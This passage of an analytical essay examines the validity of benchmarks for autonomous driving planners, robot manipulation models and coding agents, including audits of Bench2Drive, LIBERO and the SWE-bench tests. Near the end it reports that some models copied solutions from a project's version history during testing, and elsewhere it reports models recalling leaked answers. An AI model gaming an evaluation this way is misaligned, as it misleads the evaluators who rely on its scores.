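| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
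| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

The two scores rank three of the 28 pairs of planners differently. Two of these pairs involve SafeDrive, which ranks third on the PDM Score and fifth on the Driving Score. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to caution. SafeDrive had the best sub-scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe margin, but it made less progress than SparseDriveV2. They argue that hesitant driving barely lowers the score in a four-second test, but over a whole route it leads to missed green lights, penalties for slowness and timeouts.

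This explanation doesn't fit their own data very well. The scores in the table use a version of Bench2Drive's rules that removes slow-driving penalties from the Driving Score and relaxes the time limit. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, the two planners that overtook it. A car that keeps well clear of others might still get stuck waiting for a gap in traffic that reacts to it, and so complete less of its route. The published averages can't show whether this happened.

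Progress was the best single predictor of the Driving Score, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The collision sub-score was the worst, at 0.45, but all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, so it barely distinguished them. Its low correlation therefore doesn't mean that avoiding collisions matters less.

The correlation of 0.90 is also uncertain because it comes from only eight planners. By a standard approximation, its 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. Much of the agreement comes from the weaker planners at the top of the table. Among the five with the highest PDM Scores, which a researcher would most want to tell apart, the correlation is only 0.60. The scores come from different groups' papers, and the planners differ in sensors, training data and size. Most of the Driving Scores come from a single run, although the same planner's score can vary by about five points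 between runs.

The gap between the two correlations also does not reliably measure how much better the PDM Score is, because only three planners appear in both comparisons and the path-error comparison used the stricter rules on slow driving. Under those rules, Hydra-NeXt scored 65.9 instead of 73.9. The safest conclusion is that the PDM Score can separate weak planners from strong ones.

### When open-loop error does predict driving

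Open-loop error can still be a useful guide when comparing models of the same design. Wang and colleagues recount that in 2025 a team at Waymo trained such models with varying amounts of data and computing power. Open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together along a power law, with each doubling of computing power bringing a predictable gain. The relationship broke down between different designs.

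The formula for compounding error may explain why both findings can hold. Expected damage depends on how often a planner makes mistakes and how well it recovers from them. Models with the same design and training probably recover in similar ways, so the one that makes fewer mistakes also drives better. Models with different designs can make equally few mistakes but recover very differently.

A company that wants to know whether to collect more data for its existing planner can therefore learn a lot from a cheap open-loop test. This supports the view that data and computing power determine the pace of progress, since more of either reduced failures without any change to the test. But open-loop scores are a poor basis for choosing between rival designs, which is how researchers working on nuScenes used them.

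### Faults in the closed-loop test

The comparison of scores takes Bench2Drive as the standard of good driving, but closed-loop tests also have faults. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) object that the hand-built traffic situations in CARLA benchmarks may not resemble real traffic. Their alternative recreates 800 situations filmed at 15 intersections in Beijing. To keep the behaviour realistic, they make the other road users follow their recorded paths, so those road users can't react to the car being tested, which is also a weakness of open-loop testing.

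In *Comfortably Stuck* (October 2026), Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues audited Bench2Drive's comfort measure. The measure divides each drive into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable if acceleration, jerk and turning stay within limits taken from human driving. Its code applied limits in radians to measurements in degrees, which made the turning figures about 57 times too large. It also assumed ten measurements a second when there were 20, which doubled the jerk figures. As a result, almost every segment in which the car moved counted as uncomfortable.

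A stationary car, by contrast, passes every comfort check. If a car drives jerkily for 10 seconds and then gets stuck for 30, it earns 30 comfortable segments out of 40, or 75%. Across eight planners, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the share of time spent standing still. UniAD and VAD had the highest comfort scores, although they had the lowest Driving Scores and stood still almost half the time.

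Correcting the code reduced the correlation only to 0.66, because seconds spent stationary still counted as comfortable. It fell to 0.06 when Aghajanzadeh and colleagues scored each stretch of road instead of each second. As a check, they compared comfort with Bench2Drive's efficiency measure, the car's speed relative to the surrounding traffic. Faster planners tended to be less comfortable, as one would expect, and the correlation was stronger with the corrected comfort measure (−0.69) than with the original (−0.41). With the original measure, planners also seemed to have to drive harshly to get a high Driving Score. With the corrected measure, they could no longer detect this trade-off among planners driving at similar speeds, although eight planners are too few to rule out a weaker one.

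The Driving Score itself has a more serious fault. Bench2Drive's default controller turns a planner's path into steering, but it sometimes steers towards the next point on the route instead. In some situations it did this in more than half of all frames. The test then no longer measures how the planner handles its own errors, which is the main reason to run a closed-loop test.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched this behaviour off on a set of ten routes. UniAD's Driving Score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. They also tested a car that ignored its sensors, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the route points. It scored 48.57, within five points of both planners' scores under the default rules. The nuScenes studies had found a similar result three years earlier, but this test was closed-loop.

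Ten routes is a small sample, and of the eight planners in the audit, the fault affects only UniAD and VAD, which use the default controller. For these two, the audit also corrected the route points, which had been much farther ahead of the car than in training. With both corrections, UniAD scored 37.58 and VAD 46.18 on all 220 routes. This reverses the order in the published scores that Wang and colleagues collected, where UniAD led 45.81 to 42.35. That lead was weak evidence that UniAD was better, because it was smaller than the normal variation between runs.

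## Robot benchmarks that reuse the training scenes

A robot manipulation benchmark is a set of tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a stove, together with the scenes they take place in and a test of success. A laboratory that wants to repeat another's robot test has to rebuild it, whereas it could simply download a driving dataset. According to *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), laboratories tend to differ in their robots, camera positions, lighting, workspaces and definitions of success. Someone also has to reset the scene after every attempt. In one study the paper cites, researchers lined up a T-shaped block by hand in the same 20 starting positions for every method they compared. Judging success can also be subjective, because a robot may finish a task clumsily.

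Shared sets of objects remove some of these differences. Competitions at a single site remove most of them, but they are so expensive that they rarely happen more than once a year. Many researchers therefore compare models in simulation, where a program resets the scene and checks the result.

### LIBERO

LIBERO is the most widely used simulated benchmark for robot models that follow instructions. In it, a single arm moves household objects. It comes with 50 human demonstrations of each task. Researchers usually train a model on these, then test it on 40 tasks with 50 attempts at each, or 2,000 in all.

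Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, describe a task by its instruction $l$, its surroundings $\mathcal{W}$, its objects $\mathcal{O}$, their starting positions $R_0$ and its success test $G$. If a prime marks the test version, LIBERO's test tasks relate to its training tasks as follows:

$$l' = l, \quad \mathcal{W}' = \mathcal{W}, \quad \mathcal{O}' = \mathcal{O}, \quad G' = G, \quad R_0' \approx R_0$$

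Only the starting positions change between training and testing, and by too little for a person to notice. A model could therefore pass by memorising one movement for each scene. The test shows whether a robot can reliably repeat a task it has practised, but not whether it can find an object or understand an instruction.

LIBERO is also close to saturation. *NF-VLA* (2026) reports a model that succeeded in 1,967 of the 2,000 attempts (98.35%), compared with 96.85% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5.

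### Moving the objects and changing the task

Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO by changing one part of LIBERO's tasks at a time. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) gives the averages for π0, the predecessor of π0.5.

| Change | π0's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 92.3% |
| Objects look different | 90.5% |
| Instruction reworded | 90.5% |
| Objects moved | 0.0% |
| Different task in a familiar scene | 0.0% |

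The model's behaviour suggests that it memorised movements. When Zhou and colleagues asked for the salad dressing but had put alphabet soup in its place, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing and left the spot empty, it closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", it still fetched the dressing. These are single examples, but they fit the scores, because a memorised movement still works when the bottle has a new label or the instruction has new wording, and fails when the bottle is somewhere else.

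LIBERO-PRO's overall score hides this pattern because it averages results across all the changes. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out in *RageVLA* that OpenVLA, an older model, scores 52% overall although it solved none of the tests with moved objects or new tasks.

### Seven kinds of change

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on a wider range of changes. Their benchmark has 10,030 altered versions of LIBERO's tasks. Averaging their results over the ten models gives the following losses.

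| Change | Average fall in success rate |
|---|---|
| Camera position | 62 points |
| Starting pose of the arm | 60 points |
| Noise in the images | 40 points |
| Layout of the objects | 30 points |
| Lighting | 30 points |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 points |
| Background | 23 points |

Changes to camera position and arm pose lowered scores most, probably because both alter the relation between what the robot sees and how it has to move. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped a great deal. With a new camera position, one model lost 37 points if it had a wrist camera and 79 if it didn't.

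Fei and colleagues found that some models hardly used the instruction, so the small loss from rewording it is weak evidence that they understand language. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well on one group of LIBERO tasks without an instruction as with one. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to go for the soup.

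Benchmark changes with similar names can test very different things. π0 scored 70% on LIBERO-Plus's altered layouts but 0% on LIBERO-PRO's altered positions. According to *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026), LIBERO-Plus shifts the target and adds distracting objects, whereas LIBERO-PRO swaps objects' positions. A robot that has memorised a route can often ignore an extra object, but it fails when another object stands where the target used to be.

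### Newer models

Newer models handle altered scenes much better than the ten that Fei and colleagues tested. On LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 (2025) succeeds about 85% of the time, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own model. That model succeeded in 96.2% of runs with a changed arm pose, compared with 6.6% for π0. Changes in camera position remain difficult, and the model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) succeeded in 69.7% of runs with them.

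On LIBERO-PRO's harder changes, the results depend heavily on how the developers trained the model.

| Model | Original LIBERO | Objects moved | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 92.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 20.8% | 0.75% |
| PatchWAM | 98.4% | 8.8% | 5.0% |
| RageVLA | – | about 58% | 52% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained by trial and error | 74.4% | 57.5% | 57.4% |

π0, π0.5 and PatchWAM, the model in *An Action Is Worth One Patch*, all learned LIBERO's tasks from the original demonstrations. Singh and Kanjilal instead rearranged the demonstrations by computer, so that RageVLA saw objects in random places and rooms, and they gave it a list of where each object was. To check that it used this list, they shuffled the positions while leaving the camera images correct, and success on one group of tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. Nearly tripling the size of the part that plans movements raised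 the LIBERO-PRO total by only one point, so varied data and explicit positions probably mattered more than size.

*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2026) used no demonstrations. Its model, Qwen3.8-27B, is a general-purpose vision-language model that takes camera images, reasons in words and outputs where the gripper should go next. It practised LIBERO's tasks in simulation and received a reward only when it completed one. Its success rate on the original tasks rose from 1.6% to 74.4%, still well below π0.5's, but dropped only about 17 points when the objects moved or the task changed.

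The gap on new tasks is smaller than 57.4% against 0.75% suggests. Singh and Kanjilal warn that LIBERO-PRO's published scores for new tasks depend on which instruction the tester gave the model. In a re-evaluation that used the instruction stored with each new task, π0.5 scored 26%. Tang and colleagues took the older 0.75% figure from Zhou and colleagues. Averaging over four kinds of change, they report 62.1% for their model and 53.3% for π0.5. Replacing the 0.75% with 26% would raise π0.5's average to nearly 60% and shrink the lead from about 9 points to between 2 and 3.

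### Ten trials are not enough

Simulators can run thousands of attempts. On real robots, researchers often make do with ten or twenty per task, and the resulting success rates are very uncertain. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses a standard formula, the Wilson interval, for the range of true success rates that is compatible with a result:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

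Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed success rate, $n$ the number of attempts, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For a robot that succeeds in 80% of its attempts, the formula gives:

| Attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 2,000 | 78% to 82% |

If two robots both have a true success rate of 65% and make ten attempts each, their scores will differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. A result of eight successes against five therefore does not clearly show that one robot is better. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent attempts per model. Many published rankings rest on smaller differences and far fewer attempts, so chance alone could explain them.

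The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) quotes a team at the Toyota Research Institute warning of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". For each task and model, the team runs 50 attempts on a real robot or 200 in simulation, in random order, without telling the evaluator which model is running. The survey adds that the number of attempts isn't always the right thing to count, because 50 attempts with one unfamiliar mug still test only one unfamiliar object.

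Reporting only the best of several results inflates success rates further. *SuperSuit* (2026) tested three saved versions of each model 20 times per task and reported the best one, which it acknowledges biases the rates upward. If all three versions had a true success rate of 70%, the highest of their measured rates would average about 79%.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a statistical test that gives credit for partial progress and lets researchers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It needed up to 70% fewer attempts than a test with a fixed number of attempts. But more attempts only make a score more precise. With 2,000 attempts on LIBERO, *NF-VLA*'s lead of 1.5 points over π0.5 is probably not chance, but it doesn't measure how either model performs in scenes that differ from the training scenes.

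### RoboArena

A benchmark can avoid reusing scenes by not fixing any. In Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues' *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks and arranged their own scenes, all with the same type of robot arm. Each comparison went as follows:

1. A central server picked two models at random and didn't tell the evaluator which they were.
2. The evaluator set up a scene and wrote an instruction.
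3. Both models attempted the task, one after the other, from closely matched starting conditions.
4. The evaluator scored each attempt from 0 to 100 for progress, said which model was better and explained why.

Because the conditions only have to match within a pair, no laboratory has to copy another's kitchen.

Turning these verdicts into a ranking requires a statistical model. The usual choice, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each robot model an ability $\theta$ and assumes that A beats B with probability

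$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

An advantage of 1 in ability means winning 73% of the time. The formula ignores the task, though, and two models can't show their difference on a task that both find trivial. Atreya and colleagues therefore sorted comparisons into groups of tasks of different difficulty:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_t \nu_t\, \sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)\,\bigl[1 - \sigma(\theta_B + \psi_{B,t} - \tau_t)\bigr]$$

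Here $\nu_t$ is the share of comparisons in group $t$, $\tau_t$ is the difficulty of its tasks, and $\psi_{A,t}$ allows model A to be unusually good or bad at them. A wins when it solves the task and B doesn't. Suppose A's ability is 1, B's is 0 and neither has a speciality. On a task of difficulty 0, A succeeds 73% of the time and B 50%, and exactly one of them succeeds in half of all comparisons. On an easy task of difficulty −3, exactly one succeeds in only about 6% of comparisons, so a tie there is weak evidence that the models are equally good. The groups and all the other values come from the preferences alone.

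Atreya and colleagues checked RoboArena's ranking against a more thorough one. After each of the 612 comparisons, the evaluator also ran the other five models on the same task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The models' average progress scores gave the reference ranking. RoboArena's ranking agreed with the reference much better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per model did. The version of RoboArena's ranking that allowed for task difficulty agreed best, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

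The check favours RoboArena somewhat, because the reference came from the same tasks and evaluators as the comparisons, while the conventional test used different ones. It shows that a small number of blind comparisons can substitute for exhaustive testing on those tasks, but not that the ranking predicts usefulness in a home or a warehouse. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* also criticises RoboArena for publishing neither confidence intervals nor the number of attempts per model. Because every scene is different, researchers can't use RoboArena to measure how a single change, such as a new camera angle, affects a model.

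### A simulator that learned from video

RoboArena still needs people and robots for every attempt. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaced both with AI models. A video generator was trained on recordings from the same type of robot to predict what the cameras would show after a given movement. Each evaluation starts from the first images of a real RoboArena attempt. The robot model chooses a movement, the generator produces the next images, and the robot model responds to those. This continues for 30 seconds in all. A separate model, GPT-4o, then watches the video and scores progress from 0 to 5.

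Across eight robot models and 4,186 generated attempts, the average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard. The evaluation took 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Eight models is a small sample, but the lower end of a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation is still about 0.94.

Partial credit improved the ranking. When GPT-4o marked each attempt only as a success or a failure, the rank correlation fell from 0.970 to 0.922. Jeon and colleagues explain that the generator sometimes makes an object vanish halfway through a task. Pass-or-fail scoring counts this as the robot's failure, while progress scoring still gives credit for what the robot did beforehand.

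A high correlation means that the simulator ranks these models in nearly the right order, but it may still mispredict how often each will succeed. Errors can build up as the generator works from its own images, much as they do for a driving planner. Jeon and colleagues say that long tasks requiring dexterity and sustained contact remain difficult, because the generator has to keep objects consistent while the robot handles them. They also ran the models in invented settings, such as a spacecraft and a mine, and found a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard. They had no real-robot results from the invented settings to compare against. The ranking barely changed with the scenery, which could also happen if the generator failed to capture what makes those places difficult.

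### The measure-target confusion

Müller uses the term "measure-target confusion" for the mistake of treating a score as the goal. People usually start sensibly, by rewarding increases in a number that tends to rise with the progress they want. Researchers then adapt their work to the number, and it stops being a good guide to that progress. Müller's example is the h-index, a citation-based count that scientists can work to raise without doing better science.

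Müller thinks robotics is especially vulnerable to problems with benchmark validity, because benchmarks need fixed conditions but robots are meant to cope with varied ones. In 2011 a senior person in robotics funding told Müller that they had "benchmarks and demos coming out of our ears", but knew that systems that worked beautifully at project reviews might do little afterwards.

Müller also offers the criterion that progress on a good measure implies at least some progress towards the target. Whether LIBERO meets this criterion depends on the target. It does fairly well if the target is a robot that copes with different lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. For Fei and colleagues' ten models, the rank correlation between LIBERO scores and average scores over the seven changes is 0.82. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models with 22 disturbances, such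 as blurred images and delayed commands. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%, but the order changed little. The largest move was from fifth place to third, among models whose original scores were within two points of each other.

LIBERO does not measure whether a robot does what it is told. PatchWAM scored 6 points higher than π0 on LIBERO but was still almost useless when the task changed. LIBERO scores had risen to nearly 100% with hardly any progress in following instructions.

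Developers can also train their models to suit a better benchmark. RageVLA's developers took no layouts from LIBERO-PRO, but their training data varied most of the same factors. The model did worst when objects looked different, the one factor the training data did not vary. This suggests that RageVLA learned to handle the kinds of variation in its training data, rather than variation in general. RoboArena is harder to train for because evaluators keep inventing tasks, though Atreya and colleagues warn that developers might eventually over-optimise for it too. Müller proposes combining better benchmarks with real-life tests and expert judgement.

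### The case for a narrow benchmark

LIBERO is still useful for developing methods. It takes few resources to run and is repeatable, and a model that can't do tasks it has practised is unlikely to succeed at new ones. *APT* (2026) uses LIBERO only to confirm that a method for better instruction-following hasn't damaged basic skill, and relies on harder tests for its main claim.

Tang and colleagues provide the best evidence for this defence. Training on LIBERO alone improved their model's performance in two other simulators, RoboDojo and RoboLab, and on a real two-armed robot, none of which were used in training.

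| Test | Before training | After training only on LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up objects (RoboDojo) | 10.7% | 39.9% |
| Aligning blocks (RoboDojo) | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| 120 tabletop tasks (RoboLab) | 5.4% | 22.1% |
| Real robot | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

The gain in aligning blocks is small enough to be due to chance, and seven successes in 30 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 41%. The other gains are too large to dismiss as chance. Training on narrow tasks can evidently produce general skills if the training method doesn't reward memorising those tasks. Since the tasks and the success test came from LIBERO, this supports the rival view that methods and data limit progress more than task specification and benchmark validity do.

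The same experiment also shows the risk of choosing between methods by a narrow score. On LIBERO, Tang and colleagues' model trails π0.5 by more than 22 points. A developer who tested only on LIBERO would have had good reason to abandon the approach without seeing how well it handled new instructions.

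## Coding benchmarks with faulty tests and leaked answers

Like robot tests, coding benchmarks have problems, even though a program can check software repairs. In 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support from two of the most widely used, SWE-bench Verified in February and SWE-Bench Pro in July. Many of their tests rejected correct repairs, and models had seen some of the answers during training.

### From a bug report to a task

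Both benchmarks descend from SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When users find a fault in such a project, they describe it in a report called an issue. A programmer then submits a fix, often with new tests that check it, in a package called a pull request. Jimenez and colleagues turned these records into tasks in three steps:

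1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests.
2. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests.
3. They ran the new tests on the code before and after the fix, and kept the task only if at least one test failed before and passed afterwards.

SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks. In each, the agent receives an issue and the whole project as it stood before the fix, on average 438,000 lines of code. It sees neither the tests nor the original fix, which changes 33 lines on average. Its repair succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do. The best model tested in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

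The method takes little work because nobody has to write a specification or a grader. But the programmers wrote the issues and tests for their own projects, not as an exam. An issue often started a discussion among people who could ask each other questions, and the tests checked the particular fix they settled on. In one task, the issue describes a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, that ignores one of its settings. The hidden test requires the exact wording of a warning message that the programmers agreed on in a discussion the agent can't see.

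### How 1,699 problems became 500

OpenAI gave that example in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), when it published a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench with the benchmark's original makers. It hired 93 developers to review 1,699 of the problems. Three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded any problem that at least one of them rated 2 or higher on either question.

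The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague issue descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. These and other faults eliminated 68.3% of the problems. OpenAI chose 500 of the rest, keeping as many of the hardest as it could and picking the others at random.

With the best harness, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. Some of the gain came from a larger share of easy problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so the original benchmark had understated what models could do.

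### How two kinds of error can hide each other

A grader can pass a wrong repair or fail a correct one. Let $s$ be the share of tasks that an agent truly solves, $a$ the share of wrong repairs that the grader passes, and $b$ the share of correct repairs that it fails. Then

$$\text{reported score} = s(1-b) + (1-s)a$$

Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, and the grader has error rates of $a = 15\%$ and $b = 10\%$.

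| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| 60 correct repairs | 54 | 6 |
| 40 wrong repairs | 6 | 34 |

The reported score of 60% matches the true score, although 12 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. The errors cancel out only for an agent that solves 60% of the tasks. With the same grader, an agent that solves 30% of the tasks scores 37.5%, and one that solves 90% scores 82.5%, so a true gap of 60 points shrinks to 45.

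The agents still rank in the correct order, however, if both error rates are the same for every agent and add up to less than 100%. The formula also limits the maximum score to $1 - b$, even for an agent that solves every task.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the benchmark caused the slow progress, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

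In 49 of these problems, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one issue in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is a request for diagrams to show the types that programmers have declared. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent can write a good solution and fail because it chose another name.

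In 26 problems, the tests checked for things that the task didn't mention. For example, one pull request in sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs in a function that finds roots. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed on the other two. The remaining seven problems had other flaws.

If no agent could fairly pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest fair score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best model scored 80.9%, about 14 problems below that, so the benchmark could have measured little further progress in programming.

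The ceiling is a rough estimate. Some of the 82 problems are unfair but solvable, because an agent may guess a missing name. The other 362 problems may also contain faults, especially tests that are too lenient, because a lenient test would not have made o3 fail. The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI selected for being hard, although The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* applied it to the whole benchmark. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that the grader rejected valid repairs for only 1 of 27 issues, but that sample is too small to rule out a rate like OpenAI's.

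### Leaked answers

SWE-bench's issues and fixes are public, so they can easily end up in a model's training data. OpenAI began to suspect that this had happened when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one problem, from the website-building toolkit Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and the model added one to its solution.

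OpenAI then tested a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for contamination. For every problem, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task, the original fix and the tests, and instructed it to find out what the model being tested had memorized. GPT-5 had 15 turns and could change its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much new detail the answers contained. When the evidence looked strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

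All three models could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes. Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the task's description and the fix, including the line numbers.

This probe shows that models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't measure how many points they gained from it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured the effect by disguising the projects. They reworded each issue, renamed files and functions (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), changed the order of the code within files, and rewrote the code near the fault without changing what it did. They ran the test suites on the reordered and rewritten code to make sure the original fault remained and everything else still worked.

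Disguising the tasks in SWE-bench Verified lowered the success rates of four models by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming had the largest effect. To check whether the disguise had made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues also applied it to tasks that were newer than the models. Agents needed more steps on these disguised tasks too, but they succeeded as often as they had on the originals. The drop on Verified therefore came largely from removing details that the models recognized.

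Some of that familiarity is useful knowledge. A programmer who has worked with Django for years also finds the right file faster, and would be slowed down if someone renamed everything. The newer tasks came from SWE-rebench, which draws on a much wider range of projects (*SWE-rebench* (2025) took its first 294 tasks from 169 projects), so the models may have known those projects less well. The 6 to 14 points are therefore better read as the value of knowing these projects than of having memorised the answers. The four models were also mostly small and cheap, and the strongest models might have lost more or less.

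Some tasks include their own answers. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), Aleithan and colleagues checked successful repairs by hand in 2024 and found that the issue or its comments contained the solution in 32.67% of them.

Leaked answers do more harm when the tests are faulty. Suppose one model has memorized the name `get_annotation`, and another is better at programming but was not trained on the fix. The first passes the pylint task and the second fails it. The rate of wrongly failed repairs, $b$, then differs between models, so the grader may not rank them correctly. OpenAI found signs that models were more likely to solve problems they had been trained on, because the training data included details that the task left out.

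### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, had designed it to avoid the known problems. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, in three sets:

- 731 public tasks from projects whose licences discourage companies from using the code in commercial products, which should also keep it out of training data
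- 858 similar tasks that Scale AI keeps private, so that it can check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones
- 276 tasks from private code that it bought from start-up companies

The tasks are also larger. The average fix changes 107 lines in four files, whereas 161 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two lines changed. To prevent failures like the one in pylint, people added a list of requirements to each task and named any functions the tests call.

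On the public tasks, GPT-5 scored 23.3% in Deng and colleagues' original release. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But GPT-5 itself scored 41.8% at its high reasoning setting in a later version of the paper, so a good part of the early gain probably came from changes in how Deng and colleagues ran the test rather than from better models.

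GPT-5 solved only 15.7% of the tasks from private code. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap between public and private scores to the difficulty of business software, but models may also have trained on the public projects. OpenAI's probe found fewer and milder cases of contamination on this benchmark than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

The tests were the bigger problem. The day after OpenAI recommended switching, an independent programmer published an audit, made with Claude's help, of 100 random tasks and urged people not to switch. Many tests barely checked the required feature. One task asked for a website to let people register without an email address, but its tests always supplied one. In another, the original programmers had written an "is not one of" rule that behaved like "is one of". The tests required this mistaken behavior, so a correct solution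 would fail.

OpenAI followed with its own audit in July, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter screened the tasks, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Two reviews of the flagged tasks ran in parallel. In one, AI agents ran the code and investigated the failures, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

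The reviewers found tests that were too strict, tasks that left out requirements, misleading instructions, and tests that missed incomplete work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, in which the instructions asked for one space but the hidden test expected two.

OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI had a commercial interest in doing so, because its GPT-5.5 trailed Claude Fable 5 on it by 21.7 points, a gap reported in CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 complete review*. But the independent audit had found the same kinds of fault months earlier, when OpenAI was still promoting the benchmark.

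### Scores above the ceiling

If 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, a model that passed only the sound tasks could score at most 70%. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3%, so it would have to have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

| | Agents' review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Ceiling if nobody could pass a broken task | 72.6% | 65.9% |
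| Tasks passed at 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Broken tasks passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks with tests that miss incomplete work | 30 | 69 |

The minimum assumes that the model passed every sound task. If it passed only 90% of them, it passed at least 109 broken tasks by the agents' count and 153 by the engineers'.

Some broken tasks are too easy to pass, which accounts for part of the excess. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in this group, and the engineers put 9.4%. Even if the model passed all of these tasks, at least 26 more passes (36 by the engineers' count) came from tasks with other faults, most of which should make a task harder.

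The model may have guessed the hidden requirements from the style of the surrounding code, in which case the reviewers were too quick to call those tasks broken. It may also have memorized the original fix during training, or found the answer during the test. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis found that some models had copied solutions from the project's version history. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which still used SWE-Bench Pro in August, changed the test environment to prevent this. It isn't possible to tell from the score alone which explanation is right.

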